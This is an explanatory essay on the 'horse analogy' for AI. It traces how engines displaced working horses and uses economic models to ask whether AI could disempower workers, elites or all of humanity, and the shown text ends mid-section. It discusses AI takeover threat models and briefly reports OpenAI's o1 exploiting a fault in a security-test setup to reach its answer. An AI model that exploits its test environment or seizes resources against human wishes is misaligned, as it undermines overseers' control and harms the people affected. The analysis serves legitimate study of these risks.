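# The horse analogy for AI: losing power to a small group, or to AI itself

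## The argument and the terms it uses

The horse analogy for artificial intelligence (AI) compares human workers with the working horses of the early twentieth century. Horses had pulled ploughs, wagons and guns for centuries, and for most of the nineteenth century new machines gave them more to do. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over nearly all of that work within a few decades, and horse numbers collapsed. Since the 1960s some economists have asked whether machines could do the same to people. More recently, writers on the risks of AI have used the comparison to support the claim that people could lose their say over society as well as their jobs.

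In the version examined here, power passes first to the few people who own or command AI, and later they lose it too. The argument has the following steps.

1. Most people's bargaining power rests on the fact that employers and states need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.
2. AI will do this work for less than a person's upkeep, that is, for less than it costs to keep a person alive and able to work.
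3. Power then passes to the small group that owns AI or commands it through a company or a government.
4. That group comes to depend on AI and loses its power too.

Conclusion: all people end up disempowered.

The horse story bears directly only on premise 2. It shows that a cheaper substitute can push the value of a worker's labour below the cost of keeping the worker, even after a long period in which technology raised demand for that labour. But horses never had any bargaining power to lose. American farms and cities depended on them in 1910, yet they had no say in anything. For premise 1, this may suggest that usefulness alone does not confer power, and that a worker must also be able to withhold the work or credibly threaten to. Power did not pass from horses to their owners, because the owners had it all along. Premise 4 lacks even a loose parallel, since no farmer lost control of the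 farm to a tractor. Support for these other premises has to come from human history and from what AI systems turn out to do.

A reader who accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth would conclude that a few people will rule everyone else, which is bad but is not the stated conclusion. The stated conclusion could be true even if premise 3 were false, since AI systems might take power from everybody without any human group holding it first.

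In the argument above, the "elite" in "elite first" is the group that gains power first, and its members need not be professionals. The phrase sometimes means instead that AI displaces highly paid professionals from their jobs before it displaces everyone else.

### From unemployment to loss of control

The comparison goes back at least to Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973. He made it in The New York Review of Books on 15 December 1966, in a review of a US government commission's report on automation. The report held that if overall demand stayed high enough, machines would cause unemployment only where workers could not or would not move to expanding industries. Leontief imagined a National (Horse) Commission sitting in 1907. Its staff would have found that employment and oats per horse were rising, and would have projected that both would keep rising. Tractors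 had not yet appeared, so the commission might even have forecast a growing share of horses in agriculture. Once horse employment began to fall, output per remaining horse would have soared. Horses would then have demanded more oats for each hour of work, which would have hastened the loss of the remaining jobs. Leontief thought that if horses had been able to vote, the likely remedies would have been tax cuts and public spending, which would not have saved them.

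He said that the fate of the horses "conceivably could, but, of course, under no circumstances would be allowed" to befall human beings. He used the fable to raise a question about how income is divided between those who work and those who own. Horses with stocks and bonds, he remarked, would have prospered long after the draft animals lost their jobs. He also thought that in a rich democracy votes and political influence increasingly determined who got what.

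Leontief kept coming back to the vote. "Human beings are not horses; they can reason", wrote Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, and in a democracy they can vote as well; he proposed a shorter working week together with income support. (He also observed there that less skilled workers often, though not always, lose their jobs first, which is the reverse of the professionals-first order.)

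The wider thesis followed in September 1982, in Scientific American's *The Distribution of Work and Income*. Leontief argued that human labour had always been the principal factor of production, but that there were reasons to think it would not remain so. Horses appear only briefly in the essay, in an example about a prosperous Iowa farm. Fifty years earlier, the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. By 1982 it had mechanised everything. Its wage income, at the going hourly rate, was probably not much higher and perhaps lower, but it lived far better on the return from its machines. The change was painless for families who stayed in farming, because they owned the machines and so received both kinds of income. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that the example leaves out something like nine in ten of the family's neighbours, who had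 left farming altogether.

Two pieces from 1983 state the analogy most fully. In a newsletter article, which Conversable Economist quotes, Leontief wrote that a farmer could not delay the switch to tractors by feeding his horses less, and that getting rid of the horses caused no political trouble, "since horses don't vote". In a chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, he wrote that the role of humans as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish" as the role of horses had. He argued that lower wages could delay this, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor, but that wages and rations can fall only so far while machines keep improving. He added that if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the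 defence budget if necessary.

In the 1966 version, the voting horses get an economic stimulus and lose everything anyway, while in the 1983 version they lose their work and get a pension. The later version is more interesting because it treats the vote as a power that survives when there is no longer demand for the voter's labour. Premise 1 effectively contradicts this. On that view, governments heed voters largely because they need them, so the vote would weaken at about the time when people had nothing else to rely on. The history of horses cannot settle which view is right. If Leontief was right, the horse problem is mostly a matter for tax and welfare policy, but if premise 1 is right, his remedy cannot be relied on.

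US unemployment did not keep rising as Leontief feared. The rate was above 10 per cent when his 1982 essay appeared, and he saw a chronic upward trend. Conversable Economist counts several later periods at 5.5 per cent or lower, though income inequality did grow. Most economists came to dismiss the analogy along with the forecast, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, which argues that they dismissed too much. Predictions that canals and railways would make horses obsolete were also wrong for decades, until a machine arrived that could replace horses in almost every task. Repeated false alarms about machines replacing workers are therefore weak evidence that it can never happen.

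In *A Farewell to Alms*, Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, asked why unskilled workers had done so well out of the Industrial Revolution when horses had done so badly (Clark 2006, a draft of the book published in 2007). Owners of land and capital typically took at least half of all income in settled agrarian societies, but they normally take less than a quarter in modern industrial ones. Economic theory did not guarantee this outcome. It implies that, as long as employers can vary the mix of machines and labour enough, every kind of labour adds something to output and there is some wage at which everyone could have a job, but it does not determine how high that wage is. For horses such a wage always existed, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed", in the published wording as quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn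 Carriage, Dublin c1900*. The draft adds that it certainly did not pay for breeding replacements.

Premise 2 therefore has to mean that *w* falls below *c*, where *w* is the most an employer would pay for a worker's time, given the machines available, and *c* is the cost of the worker's upkeep. The premise can hold even if *w* stays above zero and everyone is employed at that wage. A horse's owner bears the cost *c* and can stop paying it, but a person whose labour earns less than *c* may still live on property, relatives or the state. Premise 2 by itself therefore implies that people become dependent, not that they starve. Clark did not forecast that people would follow the horses, but he warned that nothing in the record so far guaranteed that growth would keep benefiting unskilled labour as much as it had.

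Writers then applied the analogy to AI. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* compared "peak horse" with a possible "peak human", arguing that machines had begun to replace brains as well as backs and hands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the comparison in a section called "Of horses and men" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, he assumes that substitutes for human labour are cheap and arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights hold. Under these assumptions, wages fall to roughly the price of the substitutes, perhaps below subsistence, while capital earns all the income and the humans who own it become very rich.

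Bostrom's owners are like Leontief's horses with stocks and bonds. More pessimistic writers go further. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, for example, uses horses to stand for all of humanity in *The Obsolescence of the Horse*. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) directly disputes that owners would be secure, arguing that even if humans began with all the capital and the rule of law held throughout, a competitive AI economy would not by default leave them in charge. It compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned nearly everything and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. This argument is an early form of premise 4. It rests on a second historical analogy, which the essay offers only as a guide to intuition, and the decline of the horse does not further support the argument.

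### Power, disempowerment and the three outcomes

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two kinds of power that people might lose. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. The distinction matters for the word "passes" in premise 3. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses by it, but a party can gain power-to without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and capable while the patients also gain. Bales uses the distinction to show that humans would not be powerless simply because AI was powerful. Similarly, human owners of AI could become enormously capable without making anyone else less so. Premise 3 therefore needs the further claim that the group's new abilities bring control over other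 people or take away resources those people relied on.

Disempowerment means losing the ability to shape the decisions that govern one's life and society. People who can strike, vote or refuse to fight have some influence over what happens to them, and they can lose it without ever having been in control. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects to the whole idea, asking "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" This is a good objection to the claim that humanity has steered history by plan, but the definition doesn't depend on that claim.

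Bales distinguishes three forms that the loss could take.

- Domination is subjection to illegitimate power-over. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, including the means to get food and shelter and to form social ties.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss, as a species, of influence over the course of civilisation.

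Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement do not always occur together. A dictator's well-fed subjects are dominated but not much incapacitated. Humanity under a single dictator is not disenfranchised in this sense, because a human being still makes the decisions. Premise 3 can therefore lead to the domination or incapacitation of most people, but only premise 4 leads to the disenfranchisement of humanity.

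The horses' fate looks most like incapacitation, because people stopped devoting land and feed to them. Bales gives a reason to expect something similar from very capable AI. A system that gains nothing from human labour and isn't threatened by human resistance has little incentive to control people. Active domination is more likely from systems of intermediate capability, which are strong enough to coerce people but still weak enough to have a use for them. If human labour had become worthless to very capable systems, people would have more to fear from losing land, energy and other resources than from being put to work. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a human elite, because rulers may want obedience for reasons unrelated to labour.

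Three outcomes need separate names because the horse analogy tends to blur them. Concentration of power means that a small group of people comes to hold nearly all power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* predicts that this would reinforce itself, since those on top could use their advantage in AI to secure their position. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, with no seizure of power needed. It may happen against everybody's interest; *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* likens one such case to nations stuck in an arms race that none of them wanted. AI takeover means that AI systems seize control against human wishes, and writers usually picture it as sudden.

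*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could study a slow loss of influence and respond as it happened, but a takeover by AI or a coup by humans with AI might not become apparent until it was too late. This is a reason to identify which danger a given version of the horse story describes before deciding how to respond.

Finally, alignment is how far an AI system does what someone wants, so the term is incomplete without saying who that is. *Extreme Power Concentration* starts from the lucky case in which AI reliably does what its operators want. The operators then need other people less and less, and many people lose power as a result. Alignment with the operators would make an AI takeover much less likely, but it would make premise 3 more likely. It would also leave premise 4 possible, because a small group whose AI does what the group wants may still hand over one decision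 after another, each time for a sensible reason, until the group can no longer manage without the system or judge what it is doing.

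## What happened to working horses

For a century and a half before engines replaced horses, new technology took over particular jobs that horses did but still left them with as much work as before, or more. The analogy depends on this period as much as on the later replacement, which is the part people mostly remember.

### Canals and railways

England began building canals in earnest around 1750. A horse towing a barge could move about fifty times the weight it could pull in a cart, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, and some observers concluded that the country would soon need far fewer horses for transport. But cheaper carriage led people to send far more goods, and total demand for horses held steady or grew. (Whether the canal routes themselves ended up employing more horses than before is hard to establish.)

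Railways were a greater threat to working horses, because a locomotive needed no horse at all. Before the line between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830, 22 regular coaches and about seven occasional ones ran between the two towns, according to the Annual Register's *The benefits of railways* (1832). Fully loaded, they could carry 688 people a day. The trains carried an average of 1,070 a day in less than half the time, and an inside seat cost five shillings instead of ten. *A horse-drawn society* (2008), a short history of Victorian road transport, counts 29 coaches in early 1830, four in 1831 and one in 1833, though the Annual Register counts only one in 1832. A leading coach owner called the effect "annihilation". In Doncaster, a staging post for long-distance coaches, the number of horses fell from 258 in 1839 to 60 in 1845, after five years of railway service.

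Horse use grew away from the routes that ran beside the new railway lines, because only horses could carry passengers and freight to and from the stations. Between 1851 and 1901, the number of horses in commercial passenger transport in Britain rose from 103,000 to 464,000, and the number pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000. One horse-drawn omnibus needed 11 horses a day. Horses also became more expensive. In 1872 the London and South Western Railway was paying 23 per cent more for a horse than it had five years earlier. Lowenstein notes that even the railway yards used horses to move wagons where there was no track.

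The horse-drawn city of 1900 was a recent product of industrial growth, as Edgerton (2008) stresses in *The Shock of the Old*. London had about 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to The Victorian Web. England's working horses peaked at 3.25 million only in 1901, according to a passage from Clark reproduced in The Geography of Transport Systems, and the number hauling freight in Britain was still rising in 1911. Technology also helped increase the supply of horses. *The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, a conference paper on horse populations around the world, points out that more productive farms could support more animals.

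American numbers rose further. The Victorian Web gives 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910. The later figure seems to include animals in towns while the earlier one covers only farms, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth. But *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* reports that farms alone had more than 24 million by 1910.

In both countries the railway replaced horses in one kind of work, but it could not reach the customer's door, so the more it carried, the more carting there was for horses to do.

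### Engines that could do nearly everything

Horses disappeared first from the towns. *Reshaping the Landscape*, by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2001), is the main study of the American case. It cites estimates that the number of horses kept off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a drop of 89 per cent in fifteen years, most of it in the last five.

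Farms took much longer, because the early tractor was another partial substitute. The enormous petrol tractors of the 1900s could plough, harrow and drive a threshing machine by belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced model. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first that could cultivate row crops, and it could also power the implements it towed. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, let tractors haul loads along roads and between scattered fields. Olmstead and Rhode read the farm-power studies of the time as showing that, by the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses for anything.

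People who expected farms to keep using horses were judging by the machines of their time. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor maker assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for the light jobs. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes this as false reassurance, though it accurately described what a 1915 tractor could not do. After the war, most people still could not imagine agriculture without working horses, according to Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*.

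The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode's annual series. The highest count in the farm census, which was taken less often, was in 1920. The counts below come from two US Department of Agriculture (USDA) tables, *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* and *Horses and Mules*. The last column divides these counts by the US population.

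| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Change since 1920 | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | | 238 |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% | 153 |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −70% | 50 |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −88% | 17 |

The decline accelerated. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, USDA economist Csorba (1959) reports falls of 44 per cent from 1920 to 1940, 46 per cent from 1940 to 1950 and more than 57 per cent from 1950 to 1958, or roughly 3, 6 and 10 per cent a year.

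For decades, horses and tractors worked side by side, often on the same farm. Olmstead and Rhode give the share of farms with each source of power:

| Share of US farms | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules, no tractor | 53.0% | 38.8% | 30.5% | 17.4% |
| Both | 18.6% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Tractor, no horses or mules | 4.5% | 9.5% | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| Neither | 23.9% | 26.8% | 22.6% | 24.7% |

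In 1940, sixteen years after the Farmall tractor appeared, more than half of American farms still had animals and no tractor, and about four in five farms with a tractor also kept animals. Many of the farms with neither animals nor a tractor probably hired contractors who brought their own machines. Nearly 45 per cent of farms on the northern plains had a tractor, compared with less than 4 per cent in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

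### Why it took so long

The tractor's technical limits explain much of the delay. Olmstead and Rhode tested this indirectly, using state-level data from 1920 to 1959 and a statistical model in which farm size and tractor ownership could each affect the other. Larger farms accounted for about 8 per cent of the rise in their measure of adoption, and cheaper tractors and fuel, relative to farm wages, accounted for another 22 per cent. The passage of time accounted for most of the rest, which includes the spread of information and any improvements in the machines that were not reflected in prices. That fits the view that better design mattered most, but the time share is a residual and does not measure design itself.

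Cost also slowed the switch to tractors. Many farmers did not want to go into debt for one, as Southeast AgNet's *From Horsepower to Tractor Power* (2026) describes. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and feed prices fell too. Cheaper horses and feed slowed replacement even in places that tractors had barely reached. Only 1.3 per cent of farms in those same four southern states had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920, partly because tractors and trucks were displacing animals elsewhere. Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses in part-exchange and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market.

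Horses also last a long time, so a farmer who already owned a healthy team could go on using it for years after raising a new one had stopped making sense. Olmstead and Rhode therefore looked at breeding, where the change came early. They compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing a colt. When the ratio of price to cost fell permanently by 10 per cent, breeders cut the number of colts relative to the herd by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. Registrations of breeding stallions and jacks in six important states peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s they were typically below a third of their level a decade earlier.

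USDA officials saw that too few colts were being born and warned of a coming shortage of work animals. In 1931 the department noted that breeders were producing only half of the million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts needed each year to maintain the herd. The average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

The date when tractors overtook horses therefore depends on the measure. By the mid-1920s horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of newly added farm power, except at the bottom of the Depression. Tractors supplied 40 per cent of all farm pulling power in 1930 and 65 per cent in 1940. They did not outnumber horses and mules until the 1950s. In 1954 there were 4.69 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet. The number of horses at work was among the last measures to show the change.

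### What became of the animals

Farmers mostly let their working horses grow old and did not replace them. By Csorba's yearly figures, the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 314,000 in 1940, and federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000, or 6 per cent of that figure. Olmstead and Rhode attribute the low share partly to the bonds between people and their horses, which led many farmers to keep old animals after buying a machine. The 314,000 is a net fall, and mares were still foaling, so more animals than that must have died or left the farms, and the slaughtered share of those was lower still. But Csorba's count omits any slaughter outside the inspected plants, which would raise the share.

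Slaughter rose steeply after the Second World War and peaked in 1952 at more than 357,000 animals, mostly for dog and cat food. In 1956 it equalled about 49 per cent of that year's net decline. Csorba's figures for 1940 to 1958 add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered, or roughly 30 per cent of the net decline. Slaughter seems to have played a larger part in Britain. Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse* cites a 1952 report by the Blue Cross, an animal charity, which found that 719,500 farm horses had been slaughtered since 1939, while the country's total horse population fell by an estimated 1.5 million.

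The land that had fed the horses went to other uses. American farmers used about 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor also saved the labor of about 1.7 million farm workers. Many people who left farming found jobs in other industries, but by then hardly any other industry had work for horses.

### Steady progress and sudden equivalence

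Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Horses*, a short essay published in December 2025, that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. In his account, engines improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries, which compounds to nearly fortyfold, and for the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then 90 per cent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

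Jones thought the same thing was happening to him. He and other long-serving staff had been answering about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Then Anthropic's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later he was getting 80 per cent fewer questions.

*step changes from steady progress* generalizes the idea. Suppose something improves at a constant rate and competes against a fixed standard. While it is far behind, it loses nearly every contest, so years of improvement have no visible effect. Further gains change the results substantially only when it is close to parity. People who judge by the long period without visible change will assume they have about as much time left as has already passed, when the shift from losing most contests to winning most of them will be quick.

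Jones's figure for the horses is wrong. The census counts of horses and mules fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950, from 18.9 million to 7.6 million, and horses alone also fell by 60 per cent. Jones used horses per person, which makes the drop steeper because the US population grew from about 123 million to 151 million, but the fall per person was still only 67 per cent. Starting from 1920 gives a fall of 70 per cent by 1950, or 79 per cent per person. The fall per person from 1930 reaches about 90 per cent only by 1959. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the total in 1950 at 70 per cent below its peak and the total in 1960 at 85 per cent below. This is close to the census figures, though the census fall by 1959 was slightly larger.

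Counting horses per person also makes the turning point less sharp. American farms had about 283 horses and mules per thousand people in 1900, 261 in 1910 and 238 in 1920, so the decline began before tractors had much effect. In England, the number of horses grew during the nineteenth century, but the number per person fell because so many people were moving to towns.

The idea behind the figure is sounder than the figure itself. The number of living horses is a poor guide to when engines became equivalent to them, because a horse can live for years after its work has gone. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules for work used them on fewer than ten days. Csorba's data on farm machines provide a more direct test. Multiplying the number of horse-drawn mowers by the average area each one cut gives about 139 million acres in 1941 and under 6 million in 1956, a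 fall of 96 per cent. The number of horses and mules fell by 72 per cent over the same period. Horses therefore lost nearly all their work in mowing about as fast as Jones suggests, as they had in town haulage a generation earlier.

Across the whole economy the change was slower, because engines matched horses at different tasks at different times, first in hauling people and goods around towns, then in ploughing, and only later in weeding row crops. The standard engines had to meet also rose somewhat, as breeders produced heavier and stronger farm horses into the early twentieth century. For much of their history, engines created more work for horses, so it is misleading to suggest that they made no difference to horses for most of that time.

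Jones lost most of one kind of question to AI, but answering questions was only part of his job. His experience resembles that of the Liverpool and Manchester coaches, which nearly all vanished within three years at the start of a long boom in horse transport. It is equally consistent with the start of a general replacement. How fast one task disappears doesn't show which of the two is under way, because that depends on whether the same machine, or its successors, can also do the work that the lost task used to lead to.

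Horses had long kept their work despite canals and railways, but that did not show they would keep it once an engine could also plough, weed and deliver to the door. Even that engine took decades to replace them. Almost thirty years passed between the small tractors of the 1910s and the time when most farms could do without horses, and it took nearly twenty more for the farm herd to fall below three million.

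## Why comparative advantage did not save the horse, and whether it would save workers

Horses lost their work even though there was always something useful a horse could do. Many economists expect people to keep their jobs because there will always be something useful for them to do. Their argument rests on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would, even if it is worse at making everything. Joel Mokyr and two co-authors wrote in 2015, in a passage quoted by *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, that this principle strongly suggests most workers will still have useful tasks when robots can do far more than they do now. They may well be right about the tasks, but a useful task can be worth less than the upkeep of whoever performs it.

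### One horse and one tractor

In the same essay's example, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton carried one mile) in a day. A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles, so it is better at both jobs. But each acre ploughed means 5 fewer ton-miles of haulage for the horse and 10 fewer for the tractor, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

Suppose a farmer has one of each and 3 acres to plough every day, and can sell any spare haulage at the going rate.

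| Arrangement | Horse's day | Tractor's day | Haulage left to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse ploughs | 1 acre | 2 acres, then 30 ton-miles | 30 ton-miles |
| Horse hauls | 5 ton-miles | 3 acres, then 20 ton-miles | 25 ton-miles |
| No horse | | 3 acres, then 20 ton-miles | 20 ton-miles |

The horse should plough. That frees a fifth of the tractor's day, in which the tractor can haul 10 ton-miles, twice what the horse could have hauled.

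The example has so far assumed that the horse costs nothing to keep. Suppose instead that it costs 30 cents a day, which is about right for the period. *The Horse and the Tractor* (Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein, 1921) draws on detailed accounts kept on farms in Hancock County, Illinois, and its figures for 1914 work out at about $103 a year per horse, or 28 cents a day. The haulage prices that follow are invented. At 5 cents a ton-mile, the 10 extra ton-miles bring in 50 cents, so the farmer gains 20 cents by keeping the horse. At 2 cents, they bring in 20 cents and the farmer loses 10. Below the break-even price of 3 cents, the horse is not worth feeding, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing is the same at every price.

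The real threshold was higher, because a horse had to be fed even on days it did not work. The Illinois horses averaged about three hours' work a day over the year. If a full day's work is ten hours, each full day's work had to cover more than three days of upkeep, and the break-even price in the example rises to about 10 cents. With a hired man, as Handschin and colleagues remarked, the farmer could stop the expense by laying him off when there was no work, though the man still had to eat.

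Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that a worker has some use in trade, but not that the work pays enough to live on. This is easy to miss in the usual examples because they involve two countries that could each support themselves without trade, so neither disappears if the gains are small. A worker who lives on wages needs the gain from trade to cover the whole of *c*, the cost of upkeep.

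### Why cheaper feed was not enough

Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. A reader pointed out that this makes the decline of horses puzzling. A horse could presumably plough as much in 1930 as in 1910, so cheaper feed should have made it easier to keep, unless the value of its work fell even faster. The author suggested that other costs, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's time, had not fallen and probably made horses unprofitable. He cited an AI model's estimate that feed was at most half the cost of daily upkeep.

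Feed's share is much higher in the Illinois accounts, where it averaged 72 per cent of the cost of keeping a horse from 1913 to 1918. Other costs can still explain part of the puzzle. At that share, about 22 of the 30 cents in the example would be feed. If feed prices halve, upkeep falls to about 19 cents and the break-even haulage price falls from 3 cents to 1.9. The horse that lost money at 2 cents now just covers its upkeep, but it becomes unprofitable again if the haulage price falls to 1.5 cents.

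Horse prices suggest that the value of the work did fall faster. A buyer will pay roughly what a horse's work is expected to earn over its life, minus the cost of keeping it. If upkeep had fallen by as many dollars as earnings, the price would have held up. Instead it more than halved in real terms between 1915 and 1925. It also fell relative to the cost of rearing a colt, which itself consisted largely of feed, labour and land. Olmstead and Rhode nicknamed this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to the cost of replacing it. Once the ratio is below one, buying a grown horse is cheaper than raising one. (The farm slump of the early 1920s probably depressed horse prices too, so tractors need not explain the whole fall.)

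The most likely reason for the difference is that feed had other buyers and horse work had almost none. Farm horses and mules ate the output of about 22 per cent of harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920, so most cropland was already growing something else. As horses disappeared, farmers switched the cropland that had fed them to food and fibre for people, and most of the pasture to dairy cows and beef cattle. Cattle helped hold up the price of grass, but almost nobody outside farming and haulage needed horses to pull things, and tractors were doing that work ever more cheaply.

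The farmer's own time had other uses too. USDA officials estimated that in 1944 tractors saved American farms 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of looking after animals, compared with the years around 1920. A tractor also costs little when it stands idle.

Something similar could happen to people. AI might make most manufactured goods and many services very cheap, which would lower the cost of living. But people also need land for food and housing, energy, and care from other people. If AI systems need the same land and energy, the prices of both could hold steady or rise while the value of human work falls.

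### When the land is worth more than the trade

A mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year for its feed, so a farmer who kept one gave up whatever else that land could grow. Even a productive horse's work could be worth less than those other crops.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, applied this reasoning to people in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He was answering the claim that AI systems far more capable than humans would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room. He wrote that comparative advantage does not guarantee that "Horses won't get sent to glue factories after cars roll out," or that Europeans would always have gained more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, since the land could be worth more than the trade.

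Yudkowsky's main example is sunlight. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault does not give a stranger $77 simply because he can afford to. The stranger could not sell him a biscuit for $77 either, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. By the same logic, trade would protect Earth's sunlight only if people could use it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

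The image of horses going to the glue factory is somewhat misleading as history, since most American farm horses before the Second World War were never sent to slaughter. The argument holds without it, because an owner who stops breeding horses has made the same calculation as one who sends them to slaughter.

A more important gap is ownership. The textbook gains from trade assume that each side owns what it has and can refuse a bad offer. Horses owned nothing and couldn't refuse. As long as property rights hold, a company that wants land for data centres has to buy or rent it, so landowners gain from the rising price and tenants who live on wages lose. If nobody can enforce those rights, the stronger party can take the land without trading, and the gains from trade protect no one. Yudkowsky has this second case in mind, so his argument is mainly about AI takeover and secondarily about wages.

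It also requires AI systems that always seek more energy. Yudkowsky argues that companies train AI to solve hard problems, and that this makes it persistent. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found its target computer broken, then exploited a fault in the test setup to start it and get the answer. This is good evidence that AI can persist at a set task, but much weaker evidence that it would always seek more energy. He also notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system that cared about people even slightly could easily spare that much. The remaining dispute is whether it would care at all, which economics cannot settle.

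### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the case for premise 2 without assuming that anyone takes anything by force. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. Barnett starts from a standard formula for national output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

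*L* is labour, *K* is physical capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Because *a* is less than one, the wage falls as *L* grows. If AGI can do everything a worker can, building more of it has the same effect as a vast increase in *L*.

If *a* is two-thirds and *b* is one-third, a tenfold increase in labour with no new capital cuts the wage by just over half. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage is unchanged. Barnett therefore emphasises things that investment cannot expand, above all land and energy. If a fixed supply of land has an exponent of 0.1, with 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, multiplying both labour and capital by ten lowers the wage by about 21 per cent. Technology would have to improve by about 26 per cent to make up for it.

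Barnett accepts that faster innovation could do that for many years, even after AGI is in wide use. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, more AGI means less land and energy per worker. He puts the chance of wages below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though these are guesses and do not follow from the formula.

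In a purely human economy, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die or have fewer children, which makes labour scarce and raises wages again. Barnett argues that AGI removes this floor, because machines replace the missing workers and wages can fall as low as the machines' running costs. The horse market gives this some support. After breeders cut back, the shortage of young horses should in time have raised their value. The ratio of horse prices to rearing costs recovered a little in the mid-1930s but fell again after the late 1930s as tractors spread.

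*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) reaches a more neutral result. In its model of an economy with AGI, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do the same work, because an employer will not pay a person more than the machine alternative costs. The computing needed for a given task is shrinking quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But an hour of computing also becomes more valuable as AI improves, because it can produce more elsewhere. Falling AI prices alone therefore do not show that wages will fall below upkeep.

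### Whether people and AI are perfect substitutes

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, replies directly to the horse comparison in *What About The Horses?* (2025). He concedes that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage, but argues that people will escape the horses' fate for three reasons: people and AI are not perfect substitutes, people can use new technology and capital, and AI's human owners will spend their gains on things that people make.

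A perfect substitute replaces something else at the same rate in every task. If an AI that does the work of ten software engineers is a perfect substitute for human workers, it must also be able to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks this unlikely, since even workers with and without degrees are not perfect substitutes for each other. Economists measure how substitutable workers are by the elasticity of substitution, which is how much employers change their mix of workers when relative wages change. It is just under 2 for more and less skilled workers, compared with infinity for perfect substitutes.

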